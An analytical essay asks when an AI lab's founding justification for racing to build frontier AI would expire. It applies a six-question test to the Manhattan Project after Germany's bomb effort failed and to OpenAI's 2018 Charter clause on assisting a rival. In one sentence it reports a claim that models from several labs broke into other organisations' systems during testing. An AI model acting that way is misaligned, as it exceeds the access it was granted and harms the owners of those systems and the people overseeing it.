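# Expiry Conditions for an AI Lab's Founding Strategic Justification

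## What a lab's founding justification claims and what would end it

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, commonly called labs, also believe these systems could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all present safety as part of their purpose, and all three train frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. A company that builds something it thinks is dangerous should explain why, and the usual explanation is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people had better help build it. This strategic argument is a lab's founding justification.

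The founding justification depends on facts about rivals, governments and the technology, and those facts can change. An expiry condition is a situation, named in advance, in which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a company that joined the race because it feared one reckless competitor might write down that it will leave if that competitor gives up.

### The argument step by step

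In its general form the argument has four premises.

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not this lab does.
2. Builders differ in how careful they are, and care changes the outcome.
3. A lab at the frontier can do safety research on the strongest models, draw rivals toward better practices, and gain policy leverage, which is influence on laws and government decisions that it has because it builds frontier models.
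4. These gains outweigh the harm the lab does by adding speed and competition.

Total risk is therefore lower with the lab than without it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives almost exactly this as the company's reason for existing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

People who make the argument can easily skip the fourth premise. A forum post, *If bad guys don't pause, do you?*, sets out a version of the argument in numbered steps and includes the drawback that rivals learn from the careful lab and develop their own advanced AI sooner than they otherwise would. Amodei similarly concedes that a leading company can pull others along with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

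The conclusion also depends on comparing the actual world with what would happen if the lab stopped building frontier models, including who would take its place. If its researchers, chips and customers all went to a careless rival, its departure would raise the risk. If they spread among equally careful firms, or some of them left the field, the risk might fall. Because the answer depends on what everyone else would do, a lab can't settle the question by showing that it is careful.

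### The facts that would make the premises false

The main evidence that somebody will build powerful AI is the number of groups trying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) in 37 countries. Several of these programmes were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This count is a poor guide to how many programmes could reach the frontier, but it makes it hard to believe that one lab's withdrawal would end the effort.

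A workable way to stop everyone, or at least slow them down, would falsify the premise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, this takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is a scenario input, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate the real danger. When only one lab holds back, its rivals slow only partially, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

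No such rule existed by late 2026. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September, but Gan points out that it provides for safety controls and audits without limiting speed. People disagree about whether a real stop is possible. *Against racing to AGI* treats international cooperation as a viable alternative to racing, while Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A leader who thinks this way would presumably not accept a workable stop as an expiry condition unless it bound those states too, and perhaps not even then.

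The premise that builders differ in care fails if the lab acquires many equally careful rivals. If it left, a rival would do the same things in its place, so its absence would do no harm and might even help. In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. If each additional lab instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, labs may put less into research as their number grows, but overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. However, the model holds safety effort fixed, which leaves out what a careful lab claims to add. It therefore gives a reason to think that another lab adds risk, but can't show whether a particular lab's safety effort offsets that risk.

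A careful builder might also reach the same bad outcome as a careless one. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) allows for "pessimistic scenarios" in which nobody can control systems much more capable than people.

The argument depends heavily on the lab's lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, and a very long or very short lead weakens it. If the nearest rival is three years behind, the lab could spend two years on safety and still be first, so the fear of losing its place no longer justifies training the next model now, though it may still justify having the lab. If the rival is only two weeks behind, the lab loses its position by delaying any longer than that, and the rival soon has whatever dangerous capability the lab holds back. For the cases in between, the essayist Gwern asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what good a lead of a year or two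 is if the winner then stands by while the others catch up.

Leads are also easy to misjudge. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams, warns in *Principles for the AGI Race* against racing needlessly, because a competitor close behind may have got there by copying the leader and may be unable to overtake it. A lead can also have side effects. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that players in a simplified race develop AI less safely when they fall behind. If companies behave at all like those players, a careful lab that pulls ahead makes the labs behind it less careful, which is a harm to weigh under the fourth premise.

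In 2023, Anthropic argued for the research premise in more detail than for its other premises. It reasoned that some serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It granted that smaller models could conceivably have been enough, but said they were not. The premise would fail if outside researchers did equally good work on older models, or on the newest ones through access agreements. Even if the premise holds, it supports less than people sometimes infer, because the worry in 2023 was that safety researchers would be stuck "far behind the frontier", and a lab can avoid that without being in front.

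The premise that the lab influences its rivals fails if its safety practices don't spread to them. According to Amodei, practices can spread when new recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice won them over, and those companies then take an interest in it. One can check this by asking whether rivals adopted the expensive practices as well as the cheap ones, and whether a law or a scandal would have made them do so anyway. The premise that the lab influences policy fails if governments would have made the same decisions without it, or would have listened just as closely to experts who don't build AI. This is probably the hardest premise to test, since nobody can observe what a government would otherwise have decided.

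### Three things that are not expiry conditions

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in 2023 that it planned to develop models beyond such a threshold only if safety standards could be met. This kind of rule applies to models and doesn't test whether there is still a reason to have the lab. A lab could pass every safeguard check for five years while its four main rivals adopt the same safeguards, legislators stop listening to it, and university groups get full access to everyone's models. It would have broken no rule, but its founding justification would be gone. Conversely, a model could cross a threshold before the lab can make it safe, while the case for having a careful lab remains as strong as ever.

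A promise about one model, such as holding back its release until engineers fix a fault, is narrower still. It ends when they fix the fault, regardless of what has happened to the lab's rivals.

The third thing is an employee's reason to resign. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any company equity would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on whether AI systems really have the aims their developers intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger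 stayed at the company despite holding much the same view of the risk. Lovkush, in *When would you leave Anthropic?*, argues that lab employees should regularly publish the red lines that would make them resign. Outsiders could learn a good deal from these red lines about how staff see the lab, but publishing them would not commit the lab to anything.

### Six questions for a stated condition

A lab can name an expiry condition that doesn't commit it to anything. How much a condition commits the lab to depends on which premise it tests, what the threshold is, who judges and on what evidence, when the review happens, what follows, and who may change the wording. The table applies these six criteria to an invented condition, "We would reconsider our role if other developers came to take safety as seriously as we do," and then repairs it.

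| Question | Vague version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Which premise does it test? | That rivals are less careful, by implication | That rivals are less careful, in so many words |
| What threshold? | "As seriously as we do" | Three of the four nearest rivals apply all ten safeguards on a list the lab published beforehand |
| Who judges, on what evidence? | The lab, on its own impression | Five outsiders with no money in any AI company, after inspecting each rival; a rival that refuses entry counts as failing |
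| When is the review? | No date | Every March and September |
| What follows? | The lab "reconsiders" | After two positive findings in a row, the lab stops training more capable models within 90 days and moves those staff to reliability and safety work |
| Who may change it? | The lab, at any time | The board, with the reviewers' consent and 60 days' public notice, and never during a review |

For the remedy in the fifth row, Saunders suggests shifting effort from building more capable models to making models of fixed capability more reliable. He thinks shutting down an AGI lab entirely is unrealistic.

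The repaired version still depends on evidence that may be hard to get. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that a company finds it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have and, to a significant extent, even how capable their unreleased models are. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the condition treats rivals that refuse entry. As written, two of the four rivals can keep the lab running by refusing entry, however careful they are. If a refusal counted as a pass instead, the same two could shut down the lab's frontier work by refusing, however careless they are, as long as one other rival was careful. That is the sort of damaging outcome Karnofsky fears from rigid rules. Whoever drafts the condition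 has to choose between these errors and should say which one they chose.

Real drafts also contain flawed thresholds. Commenters on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an escape clause from his earlier report on similar commitments. The clause would release a company from its promises if a developer outside the arrangement was "close to" building more capable models, but it sets no number of months for "close to".

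### Why the date of writing matters, and the case against writing at all

By the time an expiry condition might apply, the people judging it have a lot to lose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the industry's pace, noting that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Saunders doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers, and wants people without a conflict of interest involved in such decisions. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that if a pause would anger many employees, and perhaps send them off to speed up a competitor, the lab has a strong incentive never to pause. Loyalty also affects how people see the competition. Coxon told Mills that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI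 and China helped to justify pushing ahead. If that is right, a lab's staff are badly placed to judge whether its rivals are still as close and as careless as the founders assumed.

Writing a condition early at least settles the question before anyone knows which answer will be unwelcome. A forum discussion, *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, similarly advises people who join a lab to commit publicly to yellow lines that would make them seriously think about reversing course, and to red lines that would make them do it. It also suggests living on much less than a lab salary and keeping friends outside the company, so that they can still leave.

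Karnofsky gives the fullest statement of the opposing view, which is that circumstances in AI change fast and a binding promise can force a company into acts that are bad for safety. Under the invented condition above, for example, the reviewers might make their second positive finding in September, and a reckless new company might reach the frontier in October. The rule would then remove a careful lab just when its founding justification applied again. Anthropic makes a related point in its 2026 policy, which says that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

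Karnofsky also reports from experience that severe consequences distort judgment. Under the earlier RSP, a finding that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, but thinks the company made no unreasonable calls. This pressure is a reason to be wary of drastic automatic penalties, and an equally good reason to let outsiders do the judging. The research organisation GovAI is closer to Karnofsky's view. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep in practice. A commenter under Karnofsky's post replies that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

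The objection is strongest against the fifth question, what follows, and much weaker against the others. A lab could name the premise, the evidence, the judges and the date, and promise only to publish a reasoned decision when the judges report. It might find reasons to continue every time, but outsiders could read those reasons and compare them with the previous ones. Karnofsky has very low confidence that anyone can spell out robust circumstances in which a lab should pause alone, but has written a private document on what they might be, which may later become a public piece. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether those circumstances have arrived.

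## The Manhattan Project after Germany stopped being a rival

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a clear case of a founding justification expiring. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 a handful of officials knew Germany would not, but the project continued at full speed and produced the bombs that the United States dropped on Japan.

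### Why the scientists joined

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had the idea of an atomic bomb in February 1939 but tried not to think about it, because he believed scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. He explains in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that the German invasion of Poland changed his mind. He thought that if Hitler got a bomb, the only way to stop him from using it would be to threaten to retaliate with another.

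*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a memorandum by seven of the project's Chicago scientists, similarly called the knowledge that Germans were working on the weapon the "main motivation" for the American effort.

From early on, officials had a reason to build the bomb besides the fear that Germany would build one first. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) quotes a March 1942 memo in which Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's chief science adviser, wrote that using the bomb successfully might decide the war. Bush added that it would be very serious if the enemy got there first, but only this concern depended on what the Germans were doing.

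In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed where to use the first bomb, and generally favoured a Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific. Hans Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. When he learned of this discussion half a century later, he told Makhijani that he was amazed. The committee preferred a Japanese target partly because the Germans could learn more from a bomb that failed to explode, so its preference doesn't prove that the leaders' fear of Germany was a pretence.

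### What Alsos found, and who heard about it

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also controlled American intelligence on foreign atomic research. In Europe he relied mainly on the Alsos mission, a small team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) describes how the team reached Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found several German physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. The team learned very little from the physicists themselves but a great deal from their papers.

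Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, arrived on 3 December and went through the papers. The Germans had not separated any useful amount of uranium-235, which they needed for a uranium bomb. In August 1944 they had only recently begun work on a reactor and were still some way from a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had achieved almost two years earlier. Goudsmit judged that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940. According to HistoryNet, he was struck by the "pitiful smallness of the whole enterprise."

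The race had been one-sided for years. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and never built an industrial programme. Rotblat, in the Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, says the German project collapsed before the Manhattan Project had started in earnest.

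Goudsmit quickly briefed Bush, who was visiting France, on the news from Strasbourg, and Bush spoke to General Bedell Smith, chief of staff to the Allied commander, Eisenhower. Smith asked whether Eisenhower should attack faster and accept heavier casualties to finish the war before a German bomb was ready. Bush replied that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he liked. Groves accepted the finding too, though as late as March 1945 he wrote only that it "tends to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us."

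The news took much longer to reach many of the scientists. In June 1945, Franck and six colleagues wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German achievements until the last day of the European war, which came in May, five months after Bush had told Smith not to worry. One of the seven, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, told Makhijani that until Germany surrendered, they had expected it to be the target.

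Major Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence from day to day, had planned for this finding. In September 1944 he wrote that he would end Alsos's work on the bomb once there were signs that the Germans had made no progress. After Strasbourg, Goudsmit thought he might be home around Christmas. Instead, as Houghton shows, Alsos got more staff and its own equipment in January 1945. Some people in Washington wanted to remove the last doubt about Germany, but the mission's main job was now to keep German uranium, laboratories and scientists out of Soviet hands.

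### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat had doubts from the moment he reached Los Alamos in early 1944. He saw how enormous the American effort was and how far it still had to go, so he thought Germany, under attack and with fewer resources, was very unlikely to succeed. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat also recalls Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then American allies, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

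The security service made it difficult for Rotblat to leave. In a thick file, it accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of the file was invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

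Rotblat talked to colleagues before the ban and to more of them after the war. Most often, they said they had stayed out of curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their worries until peace came. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let somebody else decide. This is one man's impression, written down forty years later, but it doesn't seem self-serving, since he admits that he can't guarantee he would behave differently if it all happened again.

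In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. His departure had no visible effect on the work. A larger group might have had one by leaving. Wellerstein (2016) points out in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen* that a delay of a few months would have left the Americans with no bomb to use in the war. But most of the scientists didn't know that Germany would fail, and Rotblat couldn't tell them, so they could hardly have left together for that reason.

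### The attempts to change how the bomb was used

By the time scientists in Chicago organised, the debate had moved to using the bomb on Japan. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should do so as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist James Franck and his colleagues formed their group soon after they heard this. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that the second thoughts came from Chicago because the scientists there had finished their main task and had time to think.

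Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. If no agreement was possible, they argued, an arms race would begin as soon as the world saw the bomb, so the United States should keep it hidden for longer and build up its lead. A military censor later blacked out one of their sentences. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, reads it as a fear that other nations would come to see America as a "nascent Germany", though the word "nascent" is uncertain.

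The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, then petitioned the President. Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, carried 70 signatures including his own. It begins with the original reason for the project, which had expired. The signers had feared a German atomic attack, and "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". They asked the President not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first. Neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition* (1945).

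Neither document called for an end to building bombs. The Franck Report even assumed a substantial stockpile within five or six years if there was no international agreement. The scientists noticed that their reason for building the bomb had gone, but by then it was nearly finished, and they could only argue about its use.

Albert Einstein's regret went back further, to the letter he sent Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of a bomb. 19FortyFive quotes him telling *Newsweek* in 1947 that, had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". He could not have known this in 1939 under any expiry condition, but somebody might have learned it in 1943 if a serious intelligence effort had supported one.

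### Whether the new reasons were good ones

A reason for continuing a project can be legitimate even if it was found only after the original reason stopped applying. It may also be weaker than the original and still be sufficient, because by late 1944 the government had already spent much of the money and only had to justify finishing. But the worst harms, the deaths in the target cities and an arms race, were still to come, and a new reason had to outweigh those too.

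**Ending the war with Japan** was the best of the new reasons, and historians who defend carrying on have a strong case. Nobody knew when Japan would surrender. Ordinary air raids had already killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in Germany and Japan, so a quicker end might save Japanese lives as well as American ones. The Atomic Archive's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) records the scientific advisers' view that they had an obligation "to help save American lives in the Japanese war." Even Szilard and the other signers allowed that atomic attacks might be effective, and that the United States might be forced to make them if Japan refused fair terms. Bush's 1942 memo shows that officials did not invent this reason late.

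For scientists who had joined to deter Hitler, the project was now a different undertaking. They were making a weapon for use against Japan, which American intelligence did not regard as a potential atomic power, so there was no Japanese bomb to deter. That might still be right, but it called for a new decision that compared the bomb with the alternatives, including clearer surrender terms and the approaches that Japanese diplomats were quietly exploring. Rotblat remembers no such decision among his colleagues, only a gradual change of ideas. Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, also describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. To the extent that people changed purpose without deciding to, the new reason was a rationalisation, however good it was.

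There were two versions of the **post-war balance** argument. Groves wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union, and he said so months before the evidence found at Strasbourg removed the German threat, so he was not inventing a replacement for it. His argument was weak if the advantage was supposed to last. Franck's group thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. American intelligence had expected it in 1953 at the earliest.

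Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, gave the idealistic justification. In Longreads' *A Profile of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), he explains that the weapons had to be made "for the world to see" because they were the best argument for more reasonable relations between nations. This supports finishing a bomb and showing it to people, but it supports dropping one on a city only if a demonstration would have failed to make the point.

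Curiosity and officials' fear of Congress explain why people stayed, but neither can justify a weapon. Makhijani quotes Jack Madigan of the War Department, who predicted that Congress wouldn't investigate the project if it succeeded, and would investigate nothing else if it failed. Franck's group answered the argument that taxpayers would want a return on their money by pointing out that the country also had large stocks of poison gas, which the public did not want the army to use.

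### The six questions, and the limits of the comparison

The scientists' reason for building the bomb does well on the first of the six questions because it named the premise and the rival. But it set no threshold for when it would expire. Rotblat thought it expired when the Germans gave up their bomb project, whereas the petitioners thought the danger ended with Germany's defeat, five months after Strasbourg. In practice, Groves judged whether the reason still held, and he controlled the evidence while having another use for the bomb in mind. Nobody had set a date for a review or said what should follow from one, and the leaders could change the project's purpose without telling the staff.

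Furman's plan for Alsos was better because it named the finding that would end the mission and specified what would happen to its people. Goudsmit, Bush and Groves all accepted that finding, but the mission grew anyway because Furman's superiors were free to give it a new purpose. An expiry condition with a clear threshold and consequence does little if the people in charge can replace the goal once the condition is met.

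The comparison with AI labs has limits. The Manhattan Project belonged to a state at war, and its scientists could withdraw only their own labour, whereas a company's leaders can decide to stop building frontier models. The project also had one known rival, which lost the war. A lab has several, new ones can appear, and none is likely to give up, so its staff probably won't get evidence as clear as the Strasbourg papers.

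The two cases also differ in secrecy. In 1944 a few officials had good intelligence about the German bomb program, but most of the scientists had none. Staff at an AI lab can try their rivals' released models, though they can't see what rivals are holding back, and they can resign publicly and explain why. They therefore have less excuse for racing a competitor who has dropped out. Partly because of this history, Saunders wants labs to keep checking how close their rivals are.

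## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI also began with the fear of a single rival. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk thought it was probably worth a conversation, and that December the two men and several others announced OpenAI. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

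Several developments could have ended this reason for having OpenAI. Governments might have found a way to stop everyone, or Google might have dropped out of the race or earned Altman's trust. Another careful developer might also have reached the frontier, since Altman only wanted somebody other than Google to get there first. This more or less happened when Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, built frontier models. OpenAI could then have quit without leaving the field to Google. Altman didn't mention any of these developments in his email as a reason to stop.

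OpenAI could reply that its real worry was always that one company would dominate AI. Altman has since written something similar in an April 2026 blog post, quoted by Euronews (2026), in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wanted "no one to have the ring." But this broader worry has no obvious end, unlike the fear of Google, which ends if Google fails. Some company might always come to dominate if OpenAI left.

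The email also assumed that AI would arrive at about the same speed without OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two labs, and Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) blames their split for a race-like dynamic. Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) adds that the founders of both labs feared what companies like Google would do with AI, and that market incentives then captured both labs. These claims can't be tested, but if these writers are right, people who joined the race because they thought AI was coming anyway made it come sooner.

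### The clause, word by word

OpenAI came much closer to an expiry condition in its April 2018 Charter. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build such systems safely. It worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

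OpenAI didn't specify whose values the project must share. If a project's stated purpose is enough, almost every lab qualifies. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the official purposes of the three leading labs, and all three promise to benefit humanity. Even Google, the company Altman wanted to beat, would qualify. Perhaps none of them would if they were judged by their conduct. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems during testing. "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and a team can worry about safety constantly and still build something dangerous. A "project" might be a company, a government programme or an alliance of labs, and OpenAI didn't say whether it would assist one run by a foreign state.

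"Comes close to building AGI before we do" has two meanings. The rival may have to come close before OpenAI does, or be on course to finish before OpenAI does. A lab that starts well and then slows down could satisfy the first meaning but not the second. Neither meaning covers a tie, although two equally advanced labs would be in the sort of late race that OpenAI feared.

OpenAI's promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a leading rival describes a real sacrifice but doesn't specify its size, leaving the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI might only stop training models that compete with the rival's, or it might also withdraw products that take the rival's customers. Assistance could mean sharing safety research, lending staff and chips, or merging. The rival would have to accept the help, and competition law might forbid some forms of it.

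OpenAI wrote in the clause that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Success could mean that the rival builds AGI or that it builds AGI first, and in a close race the two meanings can give different results. Suppose OpenAI and one rival are equally fast, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. If success means building AGI, the rival has met the trigger. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 84 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), and the rival is first in half of those cases. Its chance of being first is therefore 42 percent, so it hasn't met the trigger if success means building AGI first.

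Under the stricter meaning, an equally fast rival could never meet the trigger, because its chance of winning can't exceed 50 percent. If three equally fast labs each have a 60 percent chance of succeeding within two years, the chance that a given rival wins in that time falls to about 31 percent. OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared a race, but the more labs compete, the harder it is for any one project to trigger it.

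The six questions from the first section give the following results for the clause as OpenAI wrote it in 2018.

| Question | The Charter clause |
|---|---|
| Which premise does it test? | That OpenAI makes AGI safer by competing to build it, which OpenAI expected to become false once a careful rival was nearly there |
| What threshold? | Typically a better-than-even chance of success within two years, though this only "might be" the trigger |
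| Who judges, on what evidence? | No judge and no list of evidence |
| When is the review? | No date |
| What follows? | OpenAI stops competing and starts assisting, on terms to be negotiated |
| Who may change it? | No rule |

The clause does well on the first and fifth questions. Few companies have publicly promised to help a competitor win, and Saunders, the former OpenAI safety researcher, considered the promise mostly unrealistic. The worst gap is the lack of a judge, because four of the terms call for judgment: whether a project shares OpenAI's values, whether it takes safety seriously, whether it is close, and whether its chance of success is above 50 percent. OpenAI decides all four by default, and it would lose its business if it answered yes to all of them.

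In 2018, OpenAI had good reason to leave the details open. Nobody knew which projects would matter or what AGI would look like, so a precise trigger might have become outdated. But by 2026 the main rivals had been well known for years, and OpenAI could have specified most of the details.

### Whether a rival met the trigger in 2026

The argument that the trigger was met relies mostly on Altman's forecasts. In July 2026 he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), "We are now, like, in the singularity." In August, according to Not For Private Gain, he told *Time* that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If OpenAI was months away from AGI, a rival of similar strength would seem to have at least an even chance of reaching it within two years.

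Anthropic was such a rival. Karpf, whose criticism of the company appears in the first section, thought it was winning. Anthropic's legal purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, is hard to distinguish from OpenAI's mission, and it has had a written policy on catastrophic risk since 2023. By this argument, OpenAI should at least have opened talks with Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

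One reply is that Altman uses the term AGI too loosely for his forecasts to prove anything. According to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it," but a few days later called this a spiritual statement, not a literal one, and said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that in October 2025 he described AGI as a transition with no single point of arrival, and preferred to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target came within two years in March 2026, but it is a goal rather than a forecast, and it covers one occupation rather than most economically valuable work.

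This reply is fair but limited. The Charter's definition is demanding, particularly if it includes physical work, and interviews are poor evidence that anyone is about to meet it. But the company can't use equally loose evidence to show that the trigger was not met. It would need a forecast based on the Charter's definition, with a stated probability for each rival.

The words "before we do" are a bigger problem for the argument. Altman's forecast was about OpenAI's own system. If he was right, OpenAI was going to arrive first or at about the same time as a rival, and no rival had come close before it. Anyone making the argument has to show that Anthropic was ahead by enough to matter, and calling it the winner of the race at one moment doesn't show that. The 42 percent in the example above shows that a rival can be strong without being the likely winner.

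OpenAI might also argue that assisting Anthropic would do harm. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If two of the strongest labs combined, they would no longer act as a check on each other. This objection has a basis in the 2018 Charter, which promises not to let AGI "unduly concentrate power". But it is an objection to keeping the promise to assist, and doesn't affect whether a rival met the trigger. If OpenAI now thinks the two parts of its Charter conflict, it could amend the Charter and say why.

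Altman's public statements make it likely that a rival met the two-year forecast, at least on his own loose idea of AGI, but they don't establish that any rival was ahead of OpenAI. No one was responsible for judging whether the promise applied, and reasonable judges could have disagreed, depending mainly on how they read "before we do".

### The merger approach and the restructuring

In early 2023, OpenAI still treated the clause as a working part of its structure. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause and a cap on investors' returns as ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. It described the clause as a promise to assist other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them", which is a little gentler than a promise to stop competing.

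In November 2023 OpenAI's board explored a move that resembled what the clause describes. After dismissing Altman on 17 November, it approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic about taking his place and merging the two companies, according to press reports at the time. Amodei declined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member at the time, said in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had not wanted the merger, but that other directors were more open to it.

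The reports described a search for a new chief executive in the middle of a crisis, and did not suggest that Anthropic was about to build AGI, so the approach is weak evidence that the board took the clause seriously. It does show that OpenAI's directors could consider handing the company to a safety-minded competitor. But the episode also shows how little the directors could do alone. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he returned within days. They were protesting his dismissal, not a merger, but a board that ordered them to assist a rival might easily face the same threat, and if they carried it out, few people would remain to help the rival.

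The clause nearly disappeared during the restructuring that followed. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its founding documents. As Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out, the proposal did not mention the Charter, so the new company would not have inherited the promise by default. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, insisted on keeping it. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got." The restructuring did remove the other safeguard from 2023, the cap on investors' returns.

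The value of this concession depends on its wording. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI "will publish" the Charter, which both sides agree describes the principles it will use to pursue its mission. A promise to publish principles is weaker than a promise to follow them in a particular case. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI recommitted itself to the clause, but the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, where it isn't. Disputes under the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, so California could presumably sue if OpenAI removed the Charter from its website. It is much less certain that California could sue OpenAI for continuing to compete with a qualifying rival.

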